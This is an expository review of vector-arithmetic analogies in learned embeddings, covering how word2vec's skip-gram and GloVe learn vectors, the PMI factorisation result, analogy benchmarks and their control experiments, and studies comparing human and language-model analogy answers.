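# Vector-arithmetic analogies in learned embeddings, from word2vec to image and language models

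## Word vectors, how skip-gram learns them, and two kinds of vector arithmetic

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that a trained model uses to represent a word. In some models, arithmetic on these lists gives meaningful answers. For example, if you subtract the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and add that of "woman", the word nearest to the result is "queen". The best-known examples come from word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. Researchers have since looked for the same structure in models of images and speech and in large language models.

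Vector arithmetic is of interest beyond word puzzles. If a concept such as "female" or "capital city" corresponds to one fixed direction in a model's vectors, a researcher can measure how far a given vector points that way, or add the direction and see how the model's output changes. It is less clear than the famous examples suggest whether concepts work like this and why training would produce such directions.

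### Embeddings and nearness

An embedding places a word at a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. This is the model's latent space. Word2vec typically has 300 dimensions and sometimes 1,000, but two are enough to show how the arithmetic works. Here are five words with invented coordinates:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Spain | (4, 1) |
| France | (3, 2) |
| Madrid | (5, 4) |
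| Paris | (4, 6) |
| banana | (−1, 4) |

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For "Spain" and "France" the dot product is 4×3 + 1×2 = 14, the lengths are √17 and √13, and the similarity is 14/14.87, or 0.94. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. The vectors' lengths don't affect the score, so a word at (8, 2) would be as similar to "France" as "Spain" is.

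Nearest-neighbour search repeats this calculation for every word in the vocabulary and keeps the word with the highest score. "Spain" scores 0.94 with "France", 0.91 with "Madrid", 0.74 with "Paris" and 0 with "banana", so its nearest neighbour is "France". In a real model nobody picks the coordinates, and a single coordinate need not mean anything on its own, because rotating all the vectors together changes the coordinates but not the similarities.

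### How skip-gram learns its vectors

Skip-gram is the word2vec model that learns word vectors by predicting the words near a given word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced it, leaving out the non-linear hidden layer that made earlier models slow so that it could train on billions of words. Skip-gram relies on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words in similar contexts have similar meanings.

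Training starts by pairing each word in the corpus with its neighbours inside a context window. In the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany", a window of two words on either side pairs "capital" with "is", "the", "of" and "Germany". The program draws a random window width between 1 and a maximum for each word, so close neighbours enter the training data more often than distant ones.

Very common words would dominate these pairs, so the program discards many of their occurrences. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, discard each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold around 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses almost 99% of its occurrences. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, noticed that the code deletes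 these occurrences before it cuts the windows, so a window includes content words that were further away in the original text.

Every word has two vectors, an input vector used when it is the middle word and an output vector used when it is a neighbour. Goldberg and Levy found no reason for this in the literature, so they offered their own. The word "dog" seldom appears near another "dog", so the model should give that pair a low score. If the word had only one vector **v**, the score would be **v**·**v**, the squared length of **v**, which cannot be negative. After training, most users keep the input vectors as the embeddings and ignore the output vectors.

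Write **w** for the input vector of a word and **c** for the output vector of a possible neighbour. Skip-gram turns their dot product into a probability with the softmax function:

p(c | w) = exp(**w**·**c**) / Σ exp(**w**·**c′**)

The denominator sums over every word c′ in the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts both sets of vectors in small steps to raise the objective, which is the average of log p(c | w) over all the pairs in the text. This is slow because each update requires computing the sum in the denominator, and the vocabulary has somewhere between a hundred thousand and ten million words.

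Negative sampling avoids that cost by replacing the prediction with a yes-or-no question: did this pair come from the text, or is it a fake? For each real pair the program draws k random words, the negative samples, and the objective for the pair becomes

log σ(**w**·**c**) + Σ E[log σ(−**w**·**n**)]

where the sum runs over the k negative samples, **n** is the output vector of a sample, E is the average over the random draw, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rises as the dot product of the real pair grows. The others rise as the dot products of the fakes shrink. Without the fakes the task would be trivial, as Goldberg and Levy point out: make all the vectors identical, with a dot product of about 40, and the model classifies every real pair correctly while having learned nothing.

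Mikolov and colleagues found k between 5 and 20 useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew negative samples in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4. This favours rarer words somewhat, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. They chose the exponent because it worked better than the alternatives they tried.

### What the dot products measure

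In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is computing. Their answer uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, a measure of association that linguists had been using for decades. PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ]

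Here n(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, n(w) and n(c) are the totals for each word, and N is the number of all pairs. A small co-occurrence matrix, again with invented numbers, shows what the formula does:

| | Berlin | Paris | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20 | 2 | 78 | 100 |
| France | 2 | 20 | 78 | 100 |
| all other words | 28 | 28 | 744 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |

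"Germany" accounts for a tenth of the pairs and "Berlin" for a twentieth, so we would expect 5 pairs of the two in a thousand by chance. The table has 20, so the ratio is 4 and the PMI, in natural logarithms, is 1.39. For "Germany" and "Paris", the ratio is 2/5 and the PMI is −0.92. The largest count in the row is 78, for "the", but we would expect 90 by chance, so the PMI is close to zero, at −0.14. PMI removes the effect of word frequency, which mostly determines the raw counts.

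The derivation takes a few lines. Let x stand for the dot product **w**·**c** of one particular pair. In a pass through the corpus the pair comes up n(w, c) times as a real pair. It also comes up as a fake: w occurs n(w) times, each occurrence brings k random words, and a fraction n(c)/N of those are c. (Levy and Goldberg use plain word frequencies for the random draw and leave out the 3/4 power.) The part of the objective that depends on x is therefore

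n(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · n(w) · n(c)/N · log σ(−x)

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and the derivative of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

n(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · n(w) · n(c)/N · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals eˣ, this rearranges to

eˣ = [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ] · (1/k)

and taking logarithms,

**w**·**c** = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the table above, with k = 1, the classifier is trained on 20 real pairs of "Germany" and "Berlin" for every 5 fake ones. The odds that a pair is real are four to one, so the best dot product is log 4 = 1.39. With k = 5, there are 25 fake pairs for every 20 real ones, and the best dot product drops to −0.22. Every other cell also drops by log 5, so the shift carries no information about words. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, regard the shift as a harmful artefact of the algorithm.

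Skip-gram approximates a huge table of PMI values by the product of two much smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors. This is called matrix factorisation. The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others, and in practice they do not. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one negative sample per pair, the value of the objective missed the theoretical optimum by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. With too few dimensions, some cells have to be wrong, and the error falls mainly on rare pairs because frequent pairs contribute more terms to the objective. Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity, which no dot product can equal.

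However, a representation that is close to the optimum may not be good at vector arithmetic. Levy and Goldberg also built a representation directly from the table, setting every negative PMI value to zero. It came within 0.0001% of the optimum but did worse than skip-gram on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". They suspect that skip-gram did better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

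The word and context vectors also have to differ from each other. If they were the same, each entry in the PMI table would be the dot product of two vectors from the same set. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. A table of such dot products cannot have negative eigenvalues, but Allen and Hospedales note that PMI tables from typical corpora do. This generalizes the argument about "dog".

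Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) proposed the other widely used method, *GloVe*. GloVe first counts all the co-occurrences, whereas skip-gram passes over the text window by window. GloVe then uses weighted least squares to fit **w**·**c**, plus an adjustable constant for each of the two words, to the logarithm of each count.

### Adding two words and transferring an offset

Popular accounts often confuse two operations on these vectors. The first, additive composition, adds the embeddings of two words and finds the word nearest to the sum. Mikolov and colleagues reported that "Germany" + "capital" is close to "Berlin", and they listed the four nearest neighbours of several other sums. The nearest to "Vietnam" + "capital" is "Hanoi", and the nearest to "Czech" + "currency" is "koruna". But for "Russian" + "river", "Moscow" comes first and "Volga River" second. These are illustrations,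 and the paper gives no success rate for sums. It describes sums as "another kind of linear structure", distinct from the one behind analogies.

That other structure concerns offsets, the differences between embeddings. To answer "Spain is to Madrid as France is to what?", one adds the offset "Madrid" − "Spain" to "France" and finds the nearest word, excluding the three words in the question. In general, this parallelogram rule answers "A is to B as C is to ?" with the item nearest to B − A + C.

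The name comes from the parallelogram that appears when the words from the first table are plotted on a grid. The arrow from "Spain" at (4, 1) to "Madrid" at (5, 4) runs one step right and three steps up. The same arrow starting from "France" at (3, 2) ends at (4, 5), just below "Paris" at (4, 6). These arrows are opposite sides of the parallelogram, and its other two sides join "Spain" to "France" and "Madrid" to (4, 5). The rule still gives the right answer, because (4, 5) has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with "Paris" and 0.976 with "Madrid", the runner-up. Testing the rule on thousands of such questions has become the standard way to measure this structure.

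If sums worked perfectly, so that "Berlin" = "Germany" + "capital" and "Paris" = "France" + "capital", both offsets from country to city would equal the embedding of "capital", and the parallelogram would follow. The reverse does not hold, because a hundred pairs of countries and capitals could share the same offset without that offset being the embedding of "capital" or of any other word.

Sums also depend on where the zero point of the space lies, while offsets do not. If the same vector **t** is added to every embedding in the vocabulary, B − A + C and its target word both move by **t**, so the parallelogram stays intact. The sum of two words moves by 2**t** while its target moves only by **t**, so the two no longer match. A theory of why sums work must therefore explain something about the zero point, while a theory of offsets need only explain why differences between words repeat from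 pair to pair.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that models encode concepts as directions in latent space. When several concepts are present, the model's vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

For language models, the relevant vector is the hidden state, which the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) at a given layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the hidden state as a sum, h = c₁ + … + cₙ, when the concepts C₁ to Cₙ are present, with one vector for each concept. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), traced the intuition back to king − man + woman = queen.

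The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers more than one claim. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which only some need to be. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is very hard to refute. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat constant offsets, properties that a linear formula can read off, and sums of feature directions as separate hypotheses, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. The parallelogram rule falls under constant offsets, and additive composition falls under sums of feature directions.

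### Why the arithmetic was a surprise

Skip-gram's training objective contains no term for analogies. It handles one pair of words at a time, rewarding a high dot product for real pairs and a low one for fake pairs, whereas an analogy relates four words. The factorisation result determines the dot products between word vectors and context vectors, but it does not by itself explain why the difference between two word vectors should match the difference between two others. Allen and Hospedales call the parallelograms "particularly intriguing since the embeddings are not trained to achieve it".

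Word vectors from recurrent neural networks, which are highly non-linear, also got better at analogies as the training data grew. Mikolov and colleagues cited this result in response to the possible objection that linear structure in skip-gram's vectors is unsurprising because the model itself is almost linear.

Goldberg and Levy ended their 2014 note by asking why the method produces good word representations, and answered, "We don't really know." In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) still described the theoretical origin of the analogies as unclear, and offered their own explanation.

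## Scores on word-analogy tests and human ratings of analogies

Researchers first measured repeating offsets in vectors from a recurrent neural network rather than skip-gram. The network, a language model, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found, for example, that "apples" − "apple" is close to "cars" − "car". Their test, which later papers call the MSR set, has 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "work is to worked as accept is to what?"

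### The Google test set

Mikolov and colleagues wrote a broader test for the paper that introduced skip-gram. This "Google test set" became the standard one and has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. The five semantic relations are common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female words such as "brother" and "sister". The nine syntactic relations include comparatives, past tenses and plurals. They listed word pairs by hand for each relation and joined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities paired with their states gave about 2,500 questions.

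The program answers by the parallelogram rule, leaving out the three question words. Control experiments later showed that this exclusion matters a great deal. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong. Mikolov and colleagues thought 100% was probably out of reach because the models receive no information about how words are built from stems and endings. A random guess from a vocabulary of this size, however, would almost never be right.

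"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" compared four models trained on the same 320 million words, each with 640-dimensional word vectors. They were a recurrent network, a feedforward network, and the two word2vec models, CBOW and skip-gram. The feedforward network is an older kind of language model that predicts a word from a fixed number of earlier words. CBOW averages the vectors of the neighbouring words to predict the word in the middle, while skip-gram predicts the neighbouring words from the middle one.

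| Model | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

All four models captured some of the analogy structure, and the two simplest captured the most. Skip-gram's lead came from the semantic questions, where it scored more than twice as high as any other model.

Scores also rose with the amount of text and the number of dimensions. The next table gives the accuracy of CBOW on questions whose words are all among the 30,000 most frequent:

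| Dimensions | 24 million words | 98 million | 391 million | 783 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| 100 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| 300 | 23.2% | 35.3% | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| 600 | 24.0% | 36.5% | 46.6% | 50.4% |

Training on the largest text instead of the smallest raised the score by 10 points with 50-dimensional vectors and by 26 points with 600-dimensional vectors, so more text helps much less when the vectors are short. On the full test, skip-gram reached 65.6% with 1,000-dimensional vectors and 6 billion words of training text.

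Even good vectors produced some odd errors. The offset from "copper" to "Cu" correctly gave "Zn" for "zinc" and "Au" for "gold", but it gave "plutonium" for "uranium". The offset from "Japan" to "sushi" gave "bratwurst" for Germany but "tapas" for France. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised the accuracy of the best models by about 10 percentage points, as we would expect if each offset were a noisy copy of a shared one.

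These figures predate negative sampling, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced later in 2013. They used it to train 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a billion words of news. The vectors scored 59% with five negative samples per pair and 61% with fifteen. Discarding most occurrences of common words barely changed these scores, but it cut the training time with five samples from 38 minutes to 14.

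The same paper has a second test, with 3,218 questions about phrases, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?" The program first joins frequent word sequences into single tokens, so that "Toronto Maple Leafs" gets its own vector. With a billion words of training text and 300 dimensions, the best model scored 47%. With 33 billion words, 1,000 dimensions and the whole sentence as the context window, the score rose to 72%. Cutting the text to 6 billion words lowered it to 66%. The best phrase models replaced negative sampling with another shortcut, hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary in a binary tree.

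### Count-based vectors and the 3CosMul rule

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, asked whether such analogies require a neural network. They built word vectors from counts of how often words occur in each context, where a context is a particular word at a particular position up to two places before or after. Each vector has roughly 750,000 coordinates, one per context. The value of a coordinate is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and that context, with negative values set to zero. Half of the words have at most 415 nonzero coordinates. For comparison, they trained 600-dimensional skip-gram vectors on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

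Under the parallelogram rule the count-based vectors answered 45% of the Google questions and the skip-gram vectors 63%. Levy and Goldberg traced the gap largely to the rule itself. If all vectors have length one, the cosine between two of them is simply their dot product. For a candidate answer D, then,

**D**·(**B** − **A** + **C**) = cos(D, B) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, C)

The rule also divides by the length of **B** − **A** + **C**, but this length is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their order. Finding the word nearest to **B** − **A** + **C** therefore means finding a word that is similar to B and C and unlike A.

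In a sum like this, one large term can drown out the others. "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" should give "Iraq", but both kinds of vectors answered "Mosul", a large Iraqi city. These are the similarities in the count-based vectors:

| Candidate | to England | to London | to Baghdad | Sum rule | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

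"Iraq" is over half again as similar to "England" as "Mosul" is, because both are countries. But those numbers are tiny, and the similarity to "Baghdad" decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing instead, a rule they named 3CosMul:

score(D) = cos(D, B) · cos(D, C) / (cos(D, A) + ε)

The constant ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. Cosines between skip-gram vectors can be negative, so the rule first rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying is equivalent to adding logarithms, so proportional differences matter even when the numbers are small. "Iraq" scores 0.049 × 0.206 / 0.039 = 0.259, which is higher than the score for "Mosul".

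| Vectors and rule | MSR set | Google set |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, parallelogram rule | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Count-based, parallelogram rule | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Skip-gram, 3CosMul | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Count-based, 3CosMul | 56.8% | 68.2% |

With the new rule, the count-based vectors scored slightly higher than the skip-gram vectors on the Google set and slightly lower on the MSR set. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the patterns are already in the co-occurrence counts and that skip-gram preserves them. Any explanation of the analogies therefore has to start from the statistics of the text.

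The count-based vectors did better than skip-gram on geography, scoring 99% on common capitals against 91%, but worse on most verb forms. This was partly because they wrongly returned very frequent words, such as "who", which they gave as the past tense of a verb 138 times. Skip-gram also repeated some wrong answers, and returned "Fresno" for 82 questions about cities and states.

Count-based vectors also have the advantage of being human-readable. The vector for "king" has 51,409 non-zero coordinates, and the largest correspond to names of monarchs. Multiplying the vectors of two words coordinate by coordinate shows which contexts they share. "Berlin" and "Canberra" share "embassy" and "consulate-general", while "yen" and "ruble" share "devalue" and "banknote". Levy and Goldberg suggest that a word has several such aspects, and that solving an analogy means changing one aspect while keeping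 another.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that uses only the direction of the offset. It picks the D for which D − C points in the same direction as B − A, no matter how far D is from C. With skip-gram vectors, this rule answered only 15% of the Google questions. They explain that for "man is to woman as king is to what?", it tends to find female words that may have nothing to do with royalty. On a test that supplies a short list of related word pairs to rank, the direction rule scored 45% and the parallelogram rule 38%. So when any word in the vocabulary can be the answer, much of the parallelogram rule's success depends on keeping the answer close to the question words.

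### Which relations score high and which score low

An overall score depends on which relations are in the test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the two capital-city relations supply 57% of the Google set's semantic questions. Each relation in that set is built from only 20 to 70 different word pairs, so the thousands of questions are far from independent.

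BATS (the Bigger Analogy Test Set) is a more balanced test than the Google set, with 99,200 questions. It covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four types: inflection (the grammatical forms of a word), derivation (new words made by adding a prefix or suffix), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and facts about the world. When a question has several good answers, the test accepts any of them. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS.

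Gladkova and colleagues also built count-based vectors, which they compressed to 1,000 dimensions by a standard method of matrix factorisation. These averaged 22.1%, and the same relations were easy or hard for them as for GloVe. The table shows how widely their scores varied:

| Type of relation | Rough average | Best relation | Worst relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 45% | student : students, 71% | following : follows, 20% |
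| Derivation | 10% | create : recreate, 24% | life : lifeless, 0% |
| Dictionary relations | 11% | up : down, 33% | player : team, 0% |
| Facts about the world | 20% | Athens : Greece, 77% | fox : den, 0% |

The verb pair "follow : following" also reached 71%. So the parallelogram rule works well for capitals and many grammatical endings, which are also the main categories in the Google set. Gladkova and colleagues had expected inflection to be easier than meaning, but the low scores for derivation surprised them. On semantic questions, a typical error was to return another form of a word in the question. For example, "cherry is to red as potato is to what?" produced "potatoes".

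Rare words may explain a few of the failures, such as "life : lifeless", but some derivational relations scored poorly even though their words were about as frequent as those of easier relations. Changing the settings did not solve the hard relations. Scores for about half of the relations kept improving as dimensions increased to 1,200, while scores for 14 peaked earlier and then declined, and both groups included grammatical and semantic relations. A score near zero could mean either that the vectors lack the relation or that they hold it in a form that an offset cannot recover.

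### Do people complete analogies this way?

The parallelogram rule began as a theory of human reasoning, forty years before word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) represented animals as points in a space whose three dimensions correspond roughly to size, ferocity and humanness. They positioned the animals using multidimensional scaling, which places items close together if people find them similar. For example, the ideal answer to "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" lies at pig − rat + goat.

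There is usually no animal at exactly that point. The theory therefore predicts that people become less likely to choose an animal the further it is from the ideal point. A stronger version gives the probability of choosing option i, at distance dᵢ from the ideal point, as

P(i) = exp(−αdᵢ) / Σ exp(−αdⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and α is a constant that sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Rumelhart and Abrahamson ran two experiments in which people ranked the possible answers, and the results supported both versions.

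Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, tested the theory on a far wider range of words. They collected about 30 free-form answers to each of more than 800 questions. On average, about half of the people gave the most common answer. The researchers then ranked the entire vocabularies of word2vec and GloVe by three rules, starting with the parallelogram rule, and checked where the human answers ranked. The second rule, C:D similarity, ignores A and B and ranks words by their similarity to C. The third, which psychologists had proposed in 1993, ranks words by their similarity to C if A is closer to B, and by their similarity to B if A is closer to C.

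C:D similarity, which ignores the A:B pair, did best overall. When it and the parallelogram rule ranked a human answer differently, C:D similarity ranked it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The parallelogram rule was at most slightly better at predicting the most common answer, and that difference was not statistically significant.

People in a hurry may just write down a related word, so Peterson and colleagues had 665 other people rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two given word pairs were. The ratings agreed best with the cosine between the two offsets for relations such as "farmer : tractor". For synonyms, opposites and pairs such as "harmony : discordant", the cosine did not predict the ratings at all. People's ratings also violated symmetry by changing with the order of the two pairs. The rule cannot reproduce this, because the cosine between two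 offsets is the same in either order.

### Language models' answers and human ratings

People may recognise a good analogy but fail to think of one, which would make their own answers a poor test of the rule. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave 846 of the problems from the 2020 study to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then had 390 people rate human and model answers on the 7-point scale, leaving out answers that only one person or one model had given.

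Answers from five of the six models received higher average ratings than people's answers. The largest difference was 0.18 points, for GPT-5-mini. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, did no better than people. The models gave some answers that no person had given. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' answer "shock" was rated 6.38, while the highest-rated human answer, "chaos", was rated 5.62.

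The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better than the human answers did. With GloVe vectors, the parallelogram rule placed 86% of the models' answers and 78% of the human answers in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary. But C:D similarity, a cruder rule, placed more of both there, 89% of the models' answers and 84% of the human answers, so the models' answers were simply more predictable.

The ratings are clearer evidence for the parallelogram. On problems where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better than the human answers did, raters also tended to prefer the models' answers. Greater similarity to C went with a slightly smaller advantage for the models. Raters also preferred rarer words, but this did not account for the effect of the parallelogram.

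The models did better than people mostly because they gave fewer bad answers. The most common answer to a problem made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of the human ones, and many of the other human answers were weak. Part of this difference comes from the sampling settings, which stopped the four open models from choosing very unlikely words. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse. Even among these answers, those that fit the parallelogram better tended to get higher ratings.

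Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms more closely, training on 123,454 analogies and leaving out any word pair that appeared in the human or model answers. The rule's top prediction then matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of model answers, up from 6.3%. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

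C:D similarity still had the better average rank after this adjustment. Liu and colleagues object that average ranks depend heavily on a few very large misses. In the original GloVe vectors, 1% of the human answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average. The objection has less force against the 2020 result, because Peterson and colleagues had also counted how many answers each rule ranked higher than the other did, and large and small misses count equally in that comparison.

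The human ratings are biased towards obvious answers. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", raters preferred "author" to "subject", although a biography is about its subject just as a diary is about a person.

All of these parallelograms are in GloVe's space, which is separate from the language models that produced the answers, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with word vectors extracted from the four open models. The fit to a parallelogram in GloVe predicted the ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. The coefficients for the models' own single-word vectors were between 0.033 and 0.094, and they were weaker still when the models processed the words as part of the analogy. The results support the parallelogram as a description of analogies that people judge to be good, but they provide little evidence that language models find their answers by adding offsets.

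## Control experiments on the word-analogy test

Embeddings can score well on an analogy test even when the offsets between related words are not alike. The parallelogram rule picks the word nearest to B − A + C. When the offset B − A is short, that point is close to C, so the rule can find the right answer, D, simply because D is C's nearest neighbour.

Take the question "banana is to bananas as car is to what?" with these invented coordinates:

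| Word | Embedding | Cosine with B − A + C = (7, 2) | Cosine with A − B + C = (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (6, 2) | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| cars | (6, 3) | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| truck | (5, 4) | 0.922 | 0.957 |
| bananas | (2, 6) | 0.565 | 0.646 |
| banana | (1, 6) | 0.429 | 0.519 |

The offset from "banana" to "bananas" is (1, 0), and the offset from "car" to "cars" is (0, 1). These offsets are at right angles, so the plural has no consistent direction here. Adding (1, 0) to "car" gives (7, 2), and the nearest word is still "car". But the standard test removes the three question words from the candidates, so the program answers "cars" and is marked correct. It would also answer "cars" if it subtracted the offset instead of adding it.

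### Linzen's baselines

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the score comes from such neighbours. Linzen trained three sets of skip-gram vectors on web pages and Wikipedia, with context windows of two, five and ten words on either side, and ran the Google test set on each. The parallelogram rule competed with three baselines, all of which also left out the question words:

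- return the word nearest to C, ignoring A and B
- return the word nearest to B + C, ignoring A
- go the wrong way, and return the word nearest to C − (B − A)

The table gives the average scores for the parallelogram rule and two of the baselines:

| Context window | Parallelogram rule | Nearest to B + C | Nearest to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
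| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The parallelogram rule beat every baseline, so the offset does contribute something. The vectors with the two-word window had the lowest raw score but the largest lead over the baselines, so they gave the best evidence of consistent offsets.

The lead over the baselines also varied widely between relations. For plurals, choosing C's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time with the five-word window, and reversing the offset was still right 45% of the time. A good score on plurals may therefore show only that singular and plural forms lie close together. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "bad : worst", so closeness is less likely to explain any success there.

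When Linzen put the question words back among the candidates, the nearest word was C in 93% of cases and B in 5%, so the right answer was nearest in at most 2%. When the program excludes the question words, a correct answer is no longer direct evidence of where the vectors lie, although Linzen acknowledges that a person solving the analogy would exclude them too.

Linzen also reversed the questions. "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to what?" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?", which uses the same offset with its sign changed. If only the offset mattered, the score would stay the same, but it fell by 11 percentage points on average. For cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%. This relation cannot have a constant offset, because cities in the same state have different vectors but must all map to the same state vector. Common capitals do not have this problem,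 yet their score also fell, from 90% to 53%. Across relations, larger drops for the parallelogram rule tended to accompany larger drops for the nearest-neighbour baseline (a correlation of 0.72).

### Dependence on similarity between the words

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, extended these checks to BATS, the test with 40 relations. These are their results for GloVe vectors:

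| Type of relation | Question words excluded | Question words kept | Kept, right answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 59.5% | 10.5% | 72.2% |
| Derivation | 8.2% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Dictionary relations | 10.2% | 2.1% | 16.7% |
| Facts about the world | 26.3% | 10.8% | 36.7% |
| All | 26.1% | 6.0% | 34.0% |

The result is somewhat less stark in the last column, where the right word often ranks just below the question words. That is still remarkable in a vocabulary of this size. However, C's close neighbours also rank there, so the column does not show how much the offset contributed.

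Rogers and colleagues then sorted the questions by the cosine similarity between C and D. The parallelogram rule, with the question words excluded, gave the correct answer for 1.3% of the questions when the similarity was below 0.1, 17% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 86% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Word2vec vectors showed the same trend. No set of vectors can score well on every relation by placing C and D close together, because a word has many relations and cannot be close to every word it is related to.

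The answer also depends on which example pair supplies the offset. Rogers and colleagues asked for the word that stands to "marry" as "reacquire" stands to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other "re-" pairs. C and D were always "marry" and "remarry", so the distance between them never changed. Only "apply : reapply" produced "remarry". Other pairs gave "marries", "marrying", "eloped" and "fiancée". The offsets therefore differed enough to change the answer, even though the prefix has a fairly regular meaning.

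Excluding the question words can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. For "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is "white", which the program is not allowed to return because it appears in the question.

LRCos, a method that Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka introduced in 2016, avoids some of these problems. It trains a classifier to distinguish the known answers of a relation, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", from random words. It then looks for a word that is close to C and belongs to that class. LRCos correctly answered 44% of the BATS questions whether or not the question words were among the candidates. The vectors therefore hold information about these relations that a single offset does not extract. But LRCos needs only a recognisable class of answers, so its success is not evidence of parallel offsets. It also did much better when C and D were close.

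### Does the training objective imply analogies at all?

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, questioned whether we should expect these models to produce analogies. Under the distributional hypothesis, training should group "Dane" with "Frenchman" and "Danish" with "French", because the words in each pair occur in similar contexts. That assumption does not determine where each word lies within its group. Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would leave the average similarity within their group unchanged, but the analogy "French is to Frenchman as Danish is to Dane" would fail.

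Schluter's argument shows that grouping similar words is not enough to produce analogies. But skip-gram's objective also pushes the dot product of each word with each context towards their PMI. The swap would give "Dane" the high dot product with "Paris" that "Frenchman" should have, so the model would fit the text less well. The argument does not settle whether the PMI values themselves contain parallelograms.

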